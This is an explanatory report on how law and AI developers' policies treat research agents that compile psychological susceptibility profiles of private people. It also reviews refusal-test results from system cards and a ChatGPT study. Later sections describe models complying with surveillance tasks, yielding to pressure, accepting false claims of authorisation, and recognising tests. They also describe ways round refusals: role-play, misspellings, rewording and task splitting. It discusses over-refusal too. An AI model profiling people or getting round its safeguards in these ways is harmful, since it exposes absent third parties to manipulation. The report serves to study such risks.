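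These duties depend on what the system is for. A general research agent doesn't become a recruitment product just because a recruiter types Joan's name into it, but a company that turns such an agent into a tool for assessing candidates takes on a provider's duties. The Commission consulted on this distinction in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

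The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to an agent that judges Joan "emotionally fragile" from her posts.

The GDPR already restricts how recruiters can profile candidates. European regulators advised in 2017 that employers shouldn't assume they may use a candidate's social media just because it is public, and should look only at what is relevant to the job. Article 22 also limits decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that scores a candidate's "resilience" at 3 out of 10 for a recruiter who rejects everyone below 5, even though the recruiter formally makes the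 choice.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus. The AI amendments are now law, but the GDPR amendments are not.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026, delays the AI Act's high-risk rules for employment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards weren't ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the existing Article 5 bans still apply. The regulation added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, but it added nothing about psychological profiling. For the next year, the recruiter has to follow the GDPR but not the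 AI Act's high-risk rules for hiring systems.

The GDPR amendments have moved more slowly. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same information could be personal for one organisation but not for another that couldn't identify the person. Member states rejected this change when they agreed their position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The narrower definition would have made little difference to requests that start with Joan's name, but it might have mattered for companies that collect pseudonymous forum posts and leave others to identify the writers.

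Negotiations can't begin until the Parliament has a position too, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found its political groups far apart in early October. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as plans. The site's page *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) summarises a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. Joan would need the same kind of request to find out what a recruiter holds on her.

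### The same file in the United States

If Joan lived in Ohio, the marketer's file would probably be legal. The United States has no general federal privacy law. It has rules for particular uses of data, such as credit and hiring, and a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the strongest protection a job candidate would have against a recruiter who uses a profile of her psychological vulnerabilities. It covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people and supply it for decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. The information can concern someone's character, reputation or way of life, so such a profile would easily qualify. An employer who buys a report from one of these companies must get the candidate's written permission, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The company must take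 reasonable steps to make the report as accurate as possible.

The supplier of an AI research agent could face claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act even if it says it only sells software and leaves the research to its customers. The people-search site Spokeo marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the Act, and in 2012 it paid $800,000 to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2026 job applicants sued the hiring company Eightfold AI, arguing that its AI-generated assessments are reports under the Act. In 2025 federal regulators withdrew a proposed rule that would have extended the Act to many more data brokers. None of this restricts marketers, because they aren't deciding whether someone gets a job or a loan.

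The FTC can act against a marketer or broker whose practices are unfair. It has to show a substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Joan can't avoid a file she has never heard of, but injury would be harder to prove. In December 2024 the FTC took action against two brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, for selling sensitive location data. It accused them of grouping people by matters such as religion, health or pregnancy. Both cases involved millions of phones and data that people hadn't knowingly published, so they offer limited guidance on a single file compiled from an obituary and a choir's website.

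California's privacy law goes furthest, counting inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including "psychological trends" and "predispositions". The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this holds even if the business drew the inference from public sources, and that people can ask to see it. The underlying facts get less protection, because the law excludes publicly available information. If a business inferred from an obituary that Joan was lonely, she could demand to see that inference but not the obituary.

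California's ordinary right to deletion lets people have a business erase only the data it collected from them. The state's Delete Act partly fills this gap by letting residents send a single request to all registered data brokers, which have had to act on these requests since August 2026. A broker is a business that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, so a recruiter who makes a file for his own use isn't one. A small firm may be exempt from the state's privacy law altogether.

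American law places just as few limits on some government files. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how federal agencies buy location and browsing records that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The agencies argue that buying records doesn't compel anyone to hand them over. Neither this argument nor the marketer's defence that every page in his file was public accounts for the mosaic effect, in which records that reveal little separately can reveal much more when combined.

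### Two cases about selling information

In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled that an investigator who sells information about someone must take reasonable care not to expose that person to a foreseeable risk of crime. A man had paid Docusearch, an online investigation company, for information about a woman, including where she worked. A subcontractor got the address by telephoning her under a false pretext. The man then went to her workplace and killed her, and her mother sued. The court said that stalking and identity theft were foreseeable, especially when the investigator knew neither the client nor his purpose.

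Under this ruling, a company that runs a research agent has more reason to take care when it doesn't know why a user wants a file on Joan, even though it might feel safer not knowing. The ruling binds only New Hampshire, though, and concerned people who sold information by hand. The court also held that a work address wasn't private enough to support a separate claim for invasion of privacy, since anyone could have watched the woman go to work. The duty of care still applied because it came from the danger of disclosing the address, regardless of how public the address was.

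The Epsilon case is closer to a susceptibility profile. Epsilon, one of the largest American marketing companies, used data on past purchases and responses to predict who would answer a particular mailing. For about nine years, its employees sold lists of the people most likely to respond to clients who ran frauds, such as false prize notices and personalised psychic readings. Many of the victims were old. In 2021 Epsilon admitted the sales and agreed to pay $150 million, most of it to compensate victims, to resolve a charge of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. A jury later convicted two of its former executives.

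The lists covered more than 30 million people, so Epsilon paid less than $5 per person. The model had learned from people who had already fallen for similar letters, so being on a list marked someone as likely to fall for them too, and the lists didn't need to describe anyone as lonely or credulous. The Justice Department's case rested on what the employees knew about their clients. If Epsilon had sold the same lists to the same clients without knowing what the clients were doing, the fraud charge would have failed, although the victims would have lost just as much.

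### Who is responsible when an agent compiles the file

An agent has no legal personality, so a court can't fine it or order it to pay damages. Responsibility has to fall on some combination of the user, the company that offers the agent and the developer of the model.

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor and has lighter duties. If the marketer asks for a file on Joan to sell her a pension, his employer is clearly a controller. If he uses a sales tool whose maker put a field for "emotional drivers" in the standard report, the toolmaker has decided to look for weaknesses in everybody, even though the marketer never asked for Joan's. The toolmaker would have a hard time claiming that it only followed instructions, and may well be a joint controller.

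Research agents make this distinction even harder to draw, because they choose what to search for as they go. In the 2014 ruling against Google, the Court found the company to be a controller in its own right, partly because a search on someone's name produces a structured overview of that person's life. It reached this finding despite Google's argument that it merely indexed what others had published. An agent's report is far more structured than a page of links. On this reasoning, a developer that runs its own research agent for the public would probably be a controller, while one that only supplies a model to the toolmaker has a better claim to be a processor.

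This matters most in the case of the curious neighbour. The household exemption may cover him, but the GDPR's preamble says that it doesn't cover companies that provide the means for personal processing. The company behind the agent could then be the only party with any duty to Joan under the GDPR.

The AI Act's bans apply to both providers and users of AI systems. The Commission expects professional users to obey Article 5 and not to bypass safeguards. It expects providers to build in measures against foreseeable misuse, prohibit banned uses in their contracts, and respond when they learn of abuse. It doesn't expect them to monitor everything their customers do. People acting for purely personal reasons have no duties as users under the Act, but the Commission doesn't regard crime as a personal activity, so fraudsters can't claim this exemption.

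American law has no equivalent division of roles. A company that runs an agent might try to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Accusearch, a website that sold private phone records, tried this defence and lost. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the site had helped to develop the unlawful content by paying researchers to obtain it. A company whose agent writes that Joan is lonely has an even weaker claim that the words came from somebody else.

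The new EU ban on sexual images states developers' duties more precisely. A provider may not offer a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images unless the system has reasonable safeguards, and the regulation's preamble lists refusal training among them. Lawmakers haven't written a similar rule for susceptibility profiles, so developers mostly decide for themselves when an agent should refuse to write such a profile.

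## What AI developers' rules say about profiling people

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, doesn't mention susceptibility profiles. Neither do the privacy and manipulation rules that OpenAI (2025) wrote for its models. Both companies ban similar things, such as dossiers meant for harassment, requests for private information, and political letters that play on a neighbour's insecurities. An agent researching Joan has to work out which of these its file on her most resembles.

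Anthropic's policy lists what customers may not do with its models, so it can depend on what a customer intends. OpenAI's rules come from its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and gives sample requests with good and bad answers. Those rules have to work with what a model can see in a conversation. Anthropic also has a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

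OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since the October 2025 version. It announced the latest revision, dated 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This revision reorganises the text around five values. Mowshowitz compared it with an earlier version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. He also noticed that the highest level of rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. The 2025 privacy rule has therefore probably survived, though its wording may have changed.

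### Purpose, consent or content

A rule on profiling can depend on what the user wants, whether the subject agreed, or what the file contains. Anthropic's main rule on dossiers depends on the user's purpose. It bans unmasking pseudonymous people or compiling dossiers on anyone "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". A stalker's file on Joan would break this rule, but the stalker is unlikely to admit what it's for. The marketer doesn't want to harm Joan, and may sincerely believe that she needs the retirement plan he wants to sell her. His research might count as surveillance, but Anthropic doesn't define "surveil".

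Another clause bans combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties without the subject's awareness and agreement. It applies only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy", so someone must already be breaking another rule, and the clause adds little to that rule. Without this limit, it would rule out most data brokers. It also doesn't cover a recruiter who keeps the profile to himself.

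Anthropic has one broad rule against targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations. The rule also covers analysing data that somebody has already collected. Read literally, it forbids looking up a prospective landlord's old posts. But Anthropic's examples are facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations, so it presumably means more sustained monitoring.

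The July 2026 version of Anthropic's page on agents was much stricter about content. It barred customers from using agents to "create profiles based on individuals' protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances", whatever the user's purpose and even if the subject consented. Joan's widowhood is a personal circumstance, so this is the clearest ban on the marketer's file in either company's rules. The rule is also too broad, because it would stop a housing charity from using an agent to write up a client's debts before a meeting the client asked for.

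Anthropic presents that page as illustrating the Usage Policy, but the policy allows many of the files that the page forbids. For example, a customer with no bad intention may compile a file on someone's circumstances under the policy, but not under the page.

OpenAI's 2025 privacy rule was also based on content. It barred models from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, and what counted as private depended partly on context. The rule sat at the Spec's "root" level, so neither users nor companies building products on the model could switch it off. If a company making a sales tool instructed the model to include everyone's home address, the model was supposed to leave the addresses out.

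OpenAI's rule against targeted political manipulation applied even when the person being targeted asked for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him facts relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other side, but shouldn't tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason was that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Any rule based on consent has the same problem, since an agent can't check a marketer's claim that someone agreed to the research.

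### Public sources

OpenAI's privacy rule applied even to information "available somewhere online", so the marketer couldn't justify asking for Joan's home address by pointing out that a people-search site lists it.

However, the rule didn't ask models to refuse every request about a named person. In another example, a user who wants a business partnership asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company. OpenAI counted both a flat refusal and scraping the details from the web as mistakes. The model should decline to share the private details and suggest a better way to approach the company.

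Anthropic's rules are less clear about public sources. They ban collecting "private information" without permission, such as non-public contact details and health data. An obituary isn't private in that sense. The clauses on dossiers and monitoring aren't limited to private information, so they also cover public pages, but only if the purpose is harmful or the subject hasn't consented.

### Inferred weaknesses

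The closest match to a susceptibility profile is one of OpenAI's examples of political manipulation. In it, a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse and offer to draft a letter that isn't personally targeted. The request meets all three conditions of the definition.

But the rule protects only John's political views. It wouldn't apply if the letter played on the same insecurities to sell him a retirement plan. That letter does seem to fall under OpenAI's general commitment not to allow the use of its models for targeted manipulation. However, a general commitment is less useful to a model than a worked example, because the model has to decide for itself where ordinary salesmanship becomes manipulation.

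*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The new policy still forbids deceiving voters, but it has no specific rule about truthful messages aimed at a particular voter's fears.

Three other clauses in Anthropic's policy could cover Joan's loneliness, though none fits it well. One bans building or supporting techniques that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it isn't limited to workplaces or biometric data, so it could apply to an agent that reads Joan's forum posts and concludes that she is lonely. Read that literally, it would also stop someone from asking an AI whether a friend's message sounds annoyed, so Anthropic probably doesn't apply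 it that way. The clause also wouldn't cover inferring that someone is easily flattered, because that isn't an emotion.

The second bans scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent. A "persuadability" score might count as a judgement of social behaviour, but a written description of how persuadable someone is wouldn't be a score.

The third bans "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", including on the basis of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. These categories closely match those in the AI Act, but "including" leaves the list open, so exploiting grief could break this rule even though the Act's rule probably doesn't cover it. However, it bans only the exploitation itself, and a research agent finishes its work before that begins.

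OpenAI's 2025 privacy rule left open whether an inference, such as a guess that Joan is lonely, counts as private information. This also matters when the user supplies the material. OpenAI told models to carry out limited requests to reformat or analyse what a user provides, such as turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of phone numbers, without adding new disallowed content. A marketer who pastes in Joan's posts could therefore get a summary of them, but he could get a list of her weaknesses only if that list would not count as disallowed content.

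### Who gets an exception

Anthropic's surveillance rules make exceptions for journalism, content moderation, authorised security research, and legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies or courts. They also allow analysis that the subject has agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. An exception no longer applies if someone uses the work for a prohibited purpose. The exceptions don't list private investigators or small charities that want to check their treasurers. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

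OpenAI's exception depended on the subject's role instead. Models could share information about public figures if it was generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, a model could give a user the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal number. If a reporter is investigating Joan as treasurer of the flood-relief fund, Anthropic's exception covers the reporter whether or not Joan is a public figure. OpenAI's would apply only if an unpaid treasurer counts as a public figure, which neither the rule nor the mayor example makes clear.

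Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, but it names no equivalent programme for people who investigate other people. The agent therefore has to either accept or disregard a user's claim to be a reporter, which a stalker could also make.

### The three requests about Joan

The investigator, the marketer and the recruiter don't mention a harmful purpose, so the agent has no reason to refuse any of them under Anthropic's rule on dossiers. Taken literally, Anthropic's rule on monitoring people without consent would require the agent to refuse all three before looking at anything beyond a staff page.

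The page on agents gives a more sensible result for a single file. The agent could report Joan's job and professional memberships to all three and leave out her bereavement. If the marketer submitted all ten thousand names on his list, he would probably also break that page's ban on surveillance across many websites "to send communications".

OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed all three to have Joan's work email but not her home address. It was unclear whether the rules allowed them to have information about her loneliness. The case would have been clearer if any of the three had wanted to change her vote.

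Only the recruiter's request comes close to falling under a rule specific to his trade. Anthropic treats screening, ranking and rejecting candidates as high-risk, so a qualified person must review the model's recommendation and the candidate must know that AI was involved. But these duties don't cover internal research that doesn't produce a recommendation. A note that Joan can't bear to disappoint people, which he would use to talk her into changing jobs, isn't a hiring recommendation. If he asked whether to shortlist her, both duties would apply.

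### How a rule becomes behaviour

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the company built its privacy rules into the behaviour of deep research, a research agent launched in February 2025 that ran on an early version of the o3 model. OpenAI was concerned that addresses, interests, past activities and family relationships may each reveal little about a person but together give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view about their life". It recognised that deep research could produce this result, known as the mosaic effect, on request.

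The company had long trained its models to refuse requests for things like a private person's home address. For deep research, it revised its personal data policies and wrote new training examples and tests. It checked the model against 200 machine-written prompts and 55 written by people. It also added a blocklist outside the model and began monitoring for abuse after launch.

Each measure has a weakness. Training the model to refuse competes with the rest of its training, which rewarded it for finding specific information on many websites and writing comprehensive reports. OpenAI measured the model's accuracy with a test of facts about people, and noted that the model sometimes correctly found more of a well-known person's children than the answer key listed. The same skill would help it find Joan's relatives. Outside testers, whose test areas included privacy, got past some refusals with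 role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings.

A blocklist blocks only what someone thought to add. OpenAI doesn't specify what its list contains, but it's unlikely to include a payroll manager's name or her choir's website.

OpenAI described a harm that comes from combining facts, but its example of a refusal concerns a single fact. A model that has learned to withhold addresses may still put together Joan's bereavement, her empty evenings and her need to feel useful, because no single step in the search is forbidden. Catching this requires a person or a system to read the finished report. The card lists no separate check of that kind, although monitoring may catch some cases. OpenAI assessed persuasion elsewhere in the card, as a possible catastrophic risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons. A file that helps a salesman persuade a widow is partly a privacy problem and partly a persuasion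 problem, so tests that treat the two separately can easily miss it.

Splitting the work among several agents makes it harder still to notice when harmless facts combine into a profile. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 Spec prohibits models from getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so a controlling agent may not delegate a task it would have to refuse itself. But if each helper collects only harmless facts, no helper breaks a rule, and the controlling agent has to recognize what those facts reveal together.

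Monitoring can catch patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Ten thousand nearly identical requests from one sales account are easy to spot. A man who wants a file on a former partner makes only one request, so he is much more likely to escape notice unless the model refuses. Action against an account also usually comes too late to protect the first person profiled, because the user already has the file.

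If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn customers or limit, suspend or end their access. It also blocks some outputs automatically, but says a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. Rijo points out that in its previous policy, the company spoke of acting when it learned of a violation. Suspicion is a more practical standard for rules about purpose, since a company can rarely prove what a customer intended. But it's riskier for an honest investigator, whose searches may look just like a stalker's.

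Developers can also change their rules in response to what they find through monitoring. Anthropic said in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the new version drew on patterns of misuse it had seen over the past year, including in surveillance.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that this sentence remains in the October 2026 version, and adds that only using the models can show how closely they follow the spec.

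## How often models refuse in tests

Rules protect Joan only if models follow them. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it on requests that break the company's rules and publishes the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks.

In the simplest test, the model receives one harmful request and is scored on whether its answer helps with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8 reports results from this kind of test for 16 policy areas in seven languages. Safe redirections count as passes, as do flat refusals. For example, an agent would pass if it declined to give a person's home address and suggested writing to their office instead.

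Longer tests check whether the model behaves properly throughout a conversation. Anthropic's experts describe a user with a harmful aim and a set of tactics, and another Claude model plays that user, pushing a little further with each message. One set of these conversations covers tracking and surveillance.

Agent tests give the model tools and a task, so they come closest to what a research agent does. Over-refusal tests count how often the model declines requests that touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer. Without these tests, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

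### Harmful tasks on a computer

In Anthropic's main agent test, the model controls a computer in a sealed-off environment. The 112 harmful tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 each task twice, once with extended reasoning and once without, and it refused 81.70% of the time. Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public, refused 93.75%.

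Opus 4.8 therefore went along with harmful tasks nearly three times as often as Mythos Preview. It also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which refused 89.29% of them. The test had only 112 tasks, so a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance, though a gap of twelve probably isn't.

Anthropic attributes most of the difference to Opus 4.8 starting tasks without considering what they might be for. It gives the example of public data collection, which the model was more likely to treat as a straightforward technical job. This failure matters most for Joan. A request to read forty web pages and put what they mention about each person into a table looks like office work, whether the table is for a choir's newsletter or a fraud.

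The 81.70% refusal rate covers all three areas together, so the rate for surveillance alone could be higher or much lower. If surveillance made up a third of the tasks and the model refused 90% of the others (both invented figures), it would have refused only about 65% of the surveillance tasks.

Models may also miss misuse more often when operating a computer than in conversation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes an earlier system card, in which Anthropic reported kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only chats. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when a model uses a graphical interface. If so, a good score in chat tests is weak evidence of how a research agent built on the same model will behave.

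### The same request under a new name

In one long conversation, the simulated user asked Opus 4.8 for a program to classify people by religion and ideology based on their social media activity. The user first described it as "predictive threat assessment" and later as market analysis for tailored messages. Opus 4.8 still refused, saying that "a new label on the same artifact isn't a new request". It offered to help build audience groups from information people had agreed to share for that purpose, such as their stated preferences.

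The marketer could try the same thing by calling Joan's loneliness a "customer need". Anthropic's reviewers thought Opus 4.8 was consistently good at judging requests by their potential for harm rather than by the user's stated reason. If a model judges his request that way, the new name shouldn't make it more likely to comply.

The same model did surprisingly badly on the computer tasks, probably because the words "religion" and "ideology" make the classifier's purpose obvious, while a request to gather public pages contains no such warning. All three requests about Joan start with "some background", which is much more like gathering public pages than building a classifier.

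The classifier is also a single example that Anthropic chose to illustrate a strength. In Anthropic's tests without product instructions, Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on every set of long conversations, but most of the gains were within the margin of error.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic tested later models on the same 112 computer tasks. The table gives results for the models without the instructions and filters that Anthropic adds in its own products.

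| Model | Card | Single harmful requests handled safely | Acceptable single requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 97.98% | 0.36% | 81.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 84.68% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 93.75% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 94.67% | 0% | 85.71% |

The slow decline in the first column of percentages came mostly from answers about illegal drugs, so it doesn't show that models became more willing to profile people. Results on the computer tasks, which are more relevant, rose and then fell.

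Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 introduced a substantially revised set of test conversations about tracking and surveillance, because the forms of misuse had changed. In one of them, Sonnet 5 built a taxonomy for profiling people but declined to use it to classify social media posts. Anthropic's reviewers counted this as progress because the model distinguished between building a framework and applying it to real material. This is only partly reassuring, since the recruiter could ask for a candidate template with a field for "emotional drivers", then fill in Joan's entry himself or give the template to another model.

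Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model refused 93.75% of the computer tasks. Most of its gains over Opus 4.8 came on tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. It also refused fewer acceptable requests than Opus 4.8, so a model can evidently get better at refusing to compile harmful dossiers without becoming more cautious about everything else.

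The improvement didn't carry over to Anthropic's next model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, the model refused 85.71% of the computer tasks. It also did worse than the older Mythos 5 in conversations about tracking and surveillance. The eight-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce with 112 tasks. Even so, a company that moves its research agent to a more capable model can't assume that the new one will refuse at least as often.

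Fable 5.1 did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where the company gives it standing safety instructions. A firm that builds a sales tool on the bare model doesn't get these instructions and has to write its own. Anthropic also runs filters and monitoring that weren't part of the tests, so its products may stop more requests than the models did in testing.

### Refusing acceptable requests

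On claude.ai, the four models refused between 0.34% and 1.54% of acceptable single requests, slightly more than without the site's instructions. These rates are averages over all 16 policy areas, which include explosives and illegal drugs, so they don't measure how often a model refuses to help an investigator looking into false invoices or a reporter asking about a charity's treasurer.

Agents may refuse acceptable work more often than chatbots do. Anthropic also tests its models as coding agents, on 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable ones that sound suspicious, such as checking a website for security holes. It reports that Sonnet 5 helped with 91.55% of the acceptable requests and Opus 5 with 99.82%.

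That difference matters a lot if most people who look somebody up are honest. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 people who ask an agent for background on someone mean harm, and the agent refuses 17 of them. Refusing 0.6% of the other 980 would turn away about six honest people, while refusing 8% would turn away about 78, and more than four out of five of the agent's refusals would then be mistakes.

The computer test can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because it has no matching set of acceptable tasks. A model that refused to look anybody up would get full marks on the surveillance tasks, even though it couldn't help a tenant check a landlord.

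### ChatGPT and surveillance requests

In spring 2026, Hussain sent 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website and assessed every answer by hand (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026). Half the requests were worded plainly, and half were worded to get round refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 73 of all 110 (66%).

Two of the study's seven categories are close to Joan's case. ChatGPT helped with 12 of 17 requests to profile, locate or unmask individuals, and with 11 of 16 requests to infer private matters such as health or political beliefs. One plainly worded request was for a product that would covertly profile employees' psychology. ChatGPT wrote a specification for estimating each employee's stress and how likely they were to resign or complain, and added disclaimers about the GDPR and other laws. The specification doesn't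 describe any particular person, but an employer who used the tool on his staff would have something very close to susceptibility profiles.

These results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, though they look far worse. Hussain chose requests to show the range of what ChatGPT would produce, not to estimate how often it complies. Some of the requests could be ordinary engineering work, such as a facial-recognition system for many cameras. ChatGPT answered each request once, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model the public site was using. Explaining how to profile someone is also a step short of searching for that person and writing the profile.

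Many answers were neither a clear refusal nor full help, so the results depend on how a study scores them. When given a request about suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help identify dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would do it. A test that checked only for a statement of refusal would have counted this answer as a refusal. Hussain ran an established automatic classifier on the answers, and it marked 61.5% as doing what the user had asked, compared with 66.4% when the answers were scored by hand.

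Neither Paleka and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured how often a model refuses. Both teams' agents compiled files on real people, so any refusals along the way didn't stop them. Both teams built their own agents and had their subjects' consent, so the results don't show what would happen if the marketer typed Joan's name into a finished product.

### Rewording, splitting and asking again

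A single refusal rate only measures how a model responds to users who ask once and give up. Rewording a request or splitting the task into parts that look harmless separately can make a model more likely to comply. Anthropic describes a cybersecurity test in which outside testers split up hacking tasks for Fable 5.1. They produced a working attack in four of ten sessions, but each time they needed a second, weaker model to supply critical parts.

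Research agents split up their work even when nobody is trying to evade a refusal, so the component that reads an obituary may not have information about what a marketer wants from it. A test that gives the whole request to one model doesn't cover this division of work.

Users can also argue a model out of a refusal. In a few conversations about influence campaigns, Anthropic saw Opus 4.8 refuse correctly, then give way under pressure and call its earlier caution excessive. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which makes it easier for a stalker to pass as a reporter.

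Someone who wants a file on one person can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 81.7% chance of refusal, the model would refuse three times in a row only about 55% of the time (0.817³ ≈ 0.55). The true figure is probably higher, because a model that refuses a task once will often refuse it again.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. It decides what counts as a pass, and Claude models do much of the grading. The automatic grading may be a smaller problem than the choice of tasks. When Hussain had a Claude model judge ChatGPT's answers, it agreed with the human verdict on about 94% to 95% of them, depending on its instructions. The choice of tasks is harder to check, because a company can make a test easy or hard without outsiders noticing. In Anthropic's favour, it published the poor results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, which it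 could have left out.

Scores can also change because the tests change. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of the malicious coding requests. By July, it was reporting 89.42% for the same model and attributed such differences to updates to the evaluation. A five-point improvement from one system card to the next may therefore come from the test rather than the model, unless Anthropic has retested both models in the same way.

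Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal workings largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. If they grow, refusal rates in tests will overstate how often models refuse in real use.

None of the published rates measures susceptibility profiling on its own, which is the biggest gap in Joan's case. The surveillance tests measure whether a model will collect information or sort people into groups, and Anthropic measures whether its models could run a manipulative influence campaign. An agent could do well on both and still write that Joan is lonely and that a patient caller would win her over, because writing that takes only a few public facts and one piece of advice.

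A better test would use an invented person like Joan and vary only the request. Some versions would ask for her work history, others for her personal circumstances, and others for what would make her say yes. Graders would check whether the finished report linked a weakness to a way of influencing her, even if the agent had refused some steps. They would also score responses to the acceptable requests, so that a model couldn't pass by refusing to research anyone. Paleka and colleagues have already asked AI companies to test for intrusive investigation before release, and this test would fit there.

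Even then, the score would apply to only one company's model. Anthropic runs its influence-campaign tests on versions of its models with reduced safety training, to see what they could do if they didn't refuse. It reports that such a version of Opus 5 scored 26 out of 32 on a simulated campaign to inflame social divisions, while the normal version refused to take part. Open models, which people can run and modify outside a developer's control, were already good enough for Radway and colleagues' phone app and for Francis and colleagues' simulated romance scams.

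## Tests for where an agent should stop

Whoever writes a refusal test about an invented person like Joan would have to include an answer key listing what an agent should leave out of her file, and why.

The case for leaving a person's psychological weaknesses out of a profile rests on four claims. First, a susceptibility profile differs from other research because it contains a way to influence someone against her own judgement. Second, honest research rarely needs that. Third, the person who would be harmed isn't in the conversation and can't object. Fourth, the agent can't check what the user wants the profile for. Each claim faces a serious objection, and some partly succeed.

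### Influence against someone's own judgement

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer her decisions. Someone who persuades her gives her reasons and leaves the choice to her. Someone who coerces her leaves her only one acceptable option, but she knows what he is doing. Someone who manipulates her interferes with how she decides without her noticing.

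Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who put one in front of you are tempting you, but you can see what they are doing, so on this account they aren't manipulating you. A caller who told Joan "I've read that you're lonely, and I think that will make you buy from me" would also be offensive but not manipulative. Hardly any caller would say this, because a file on her weaknesses is most useful while she doesn't know about it.

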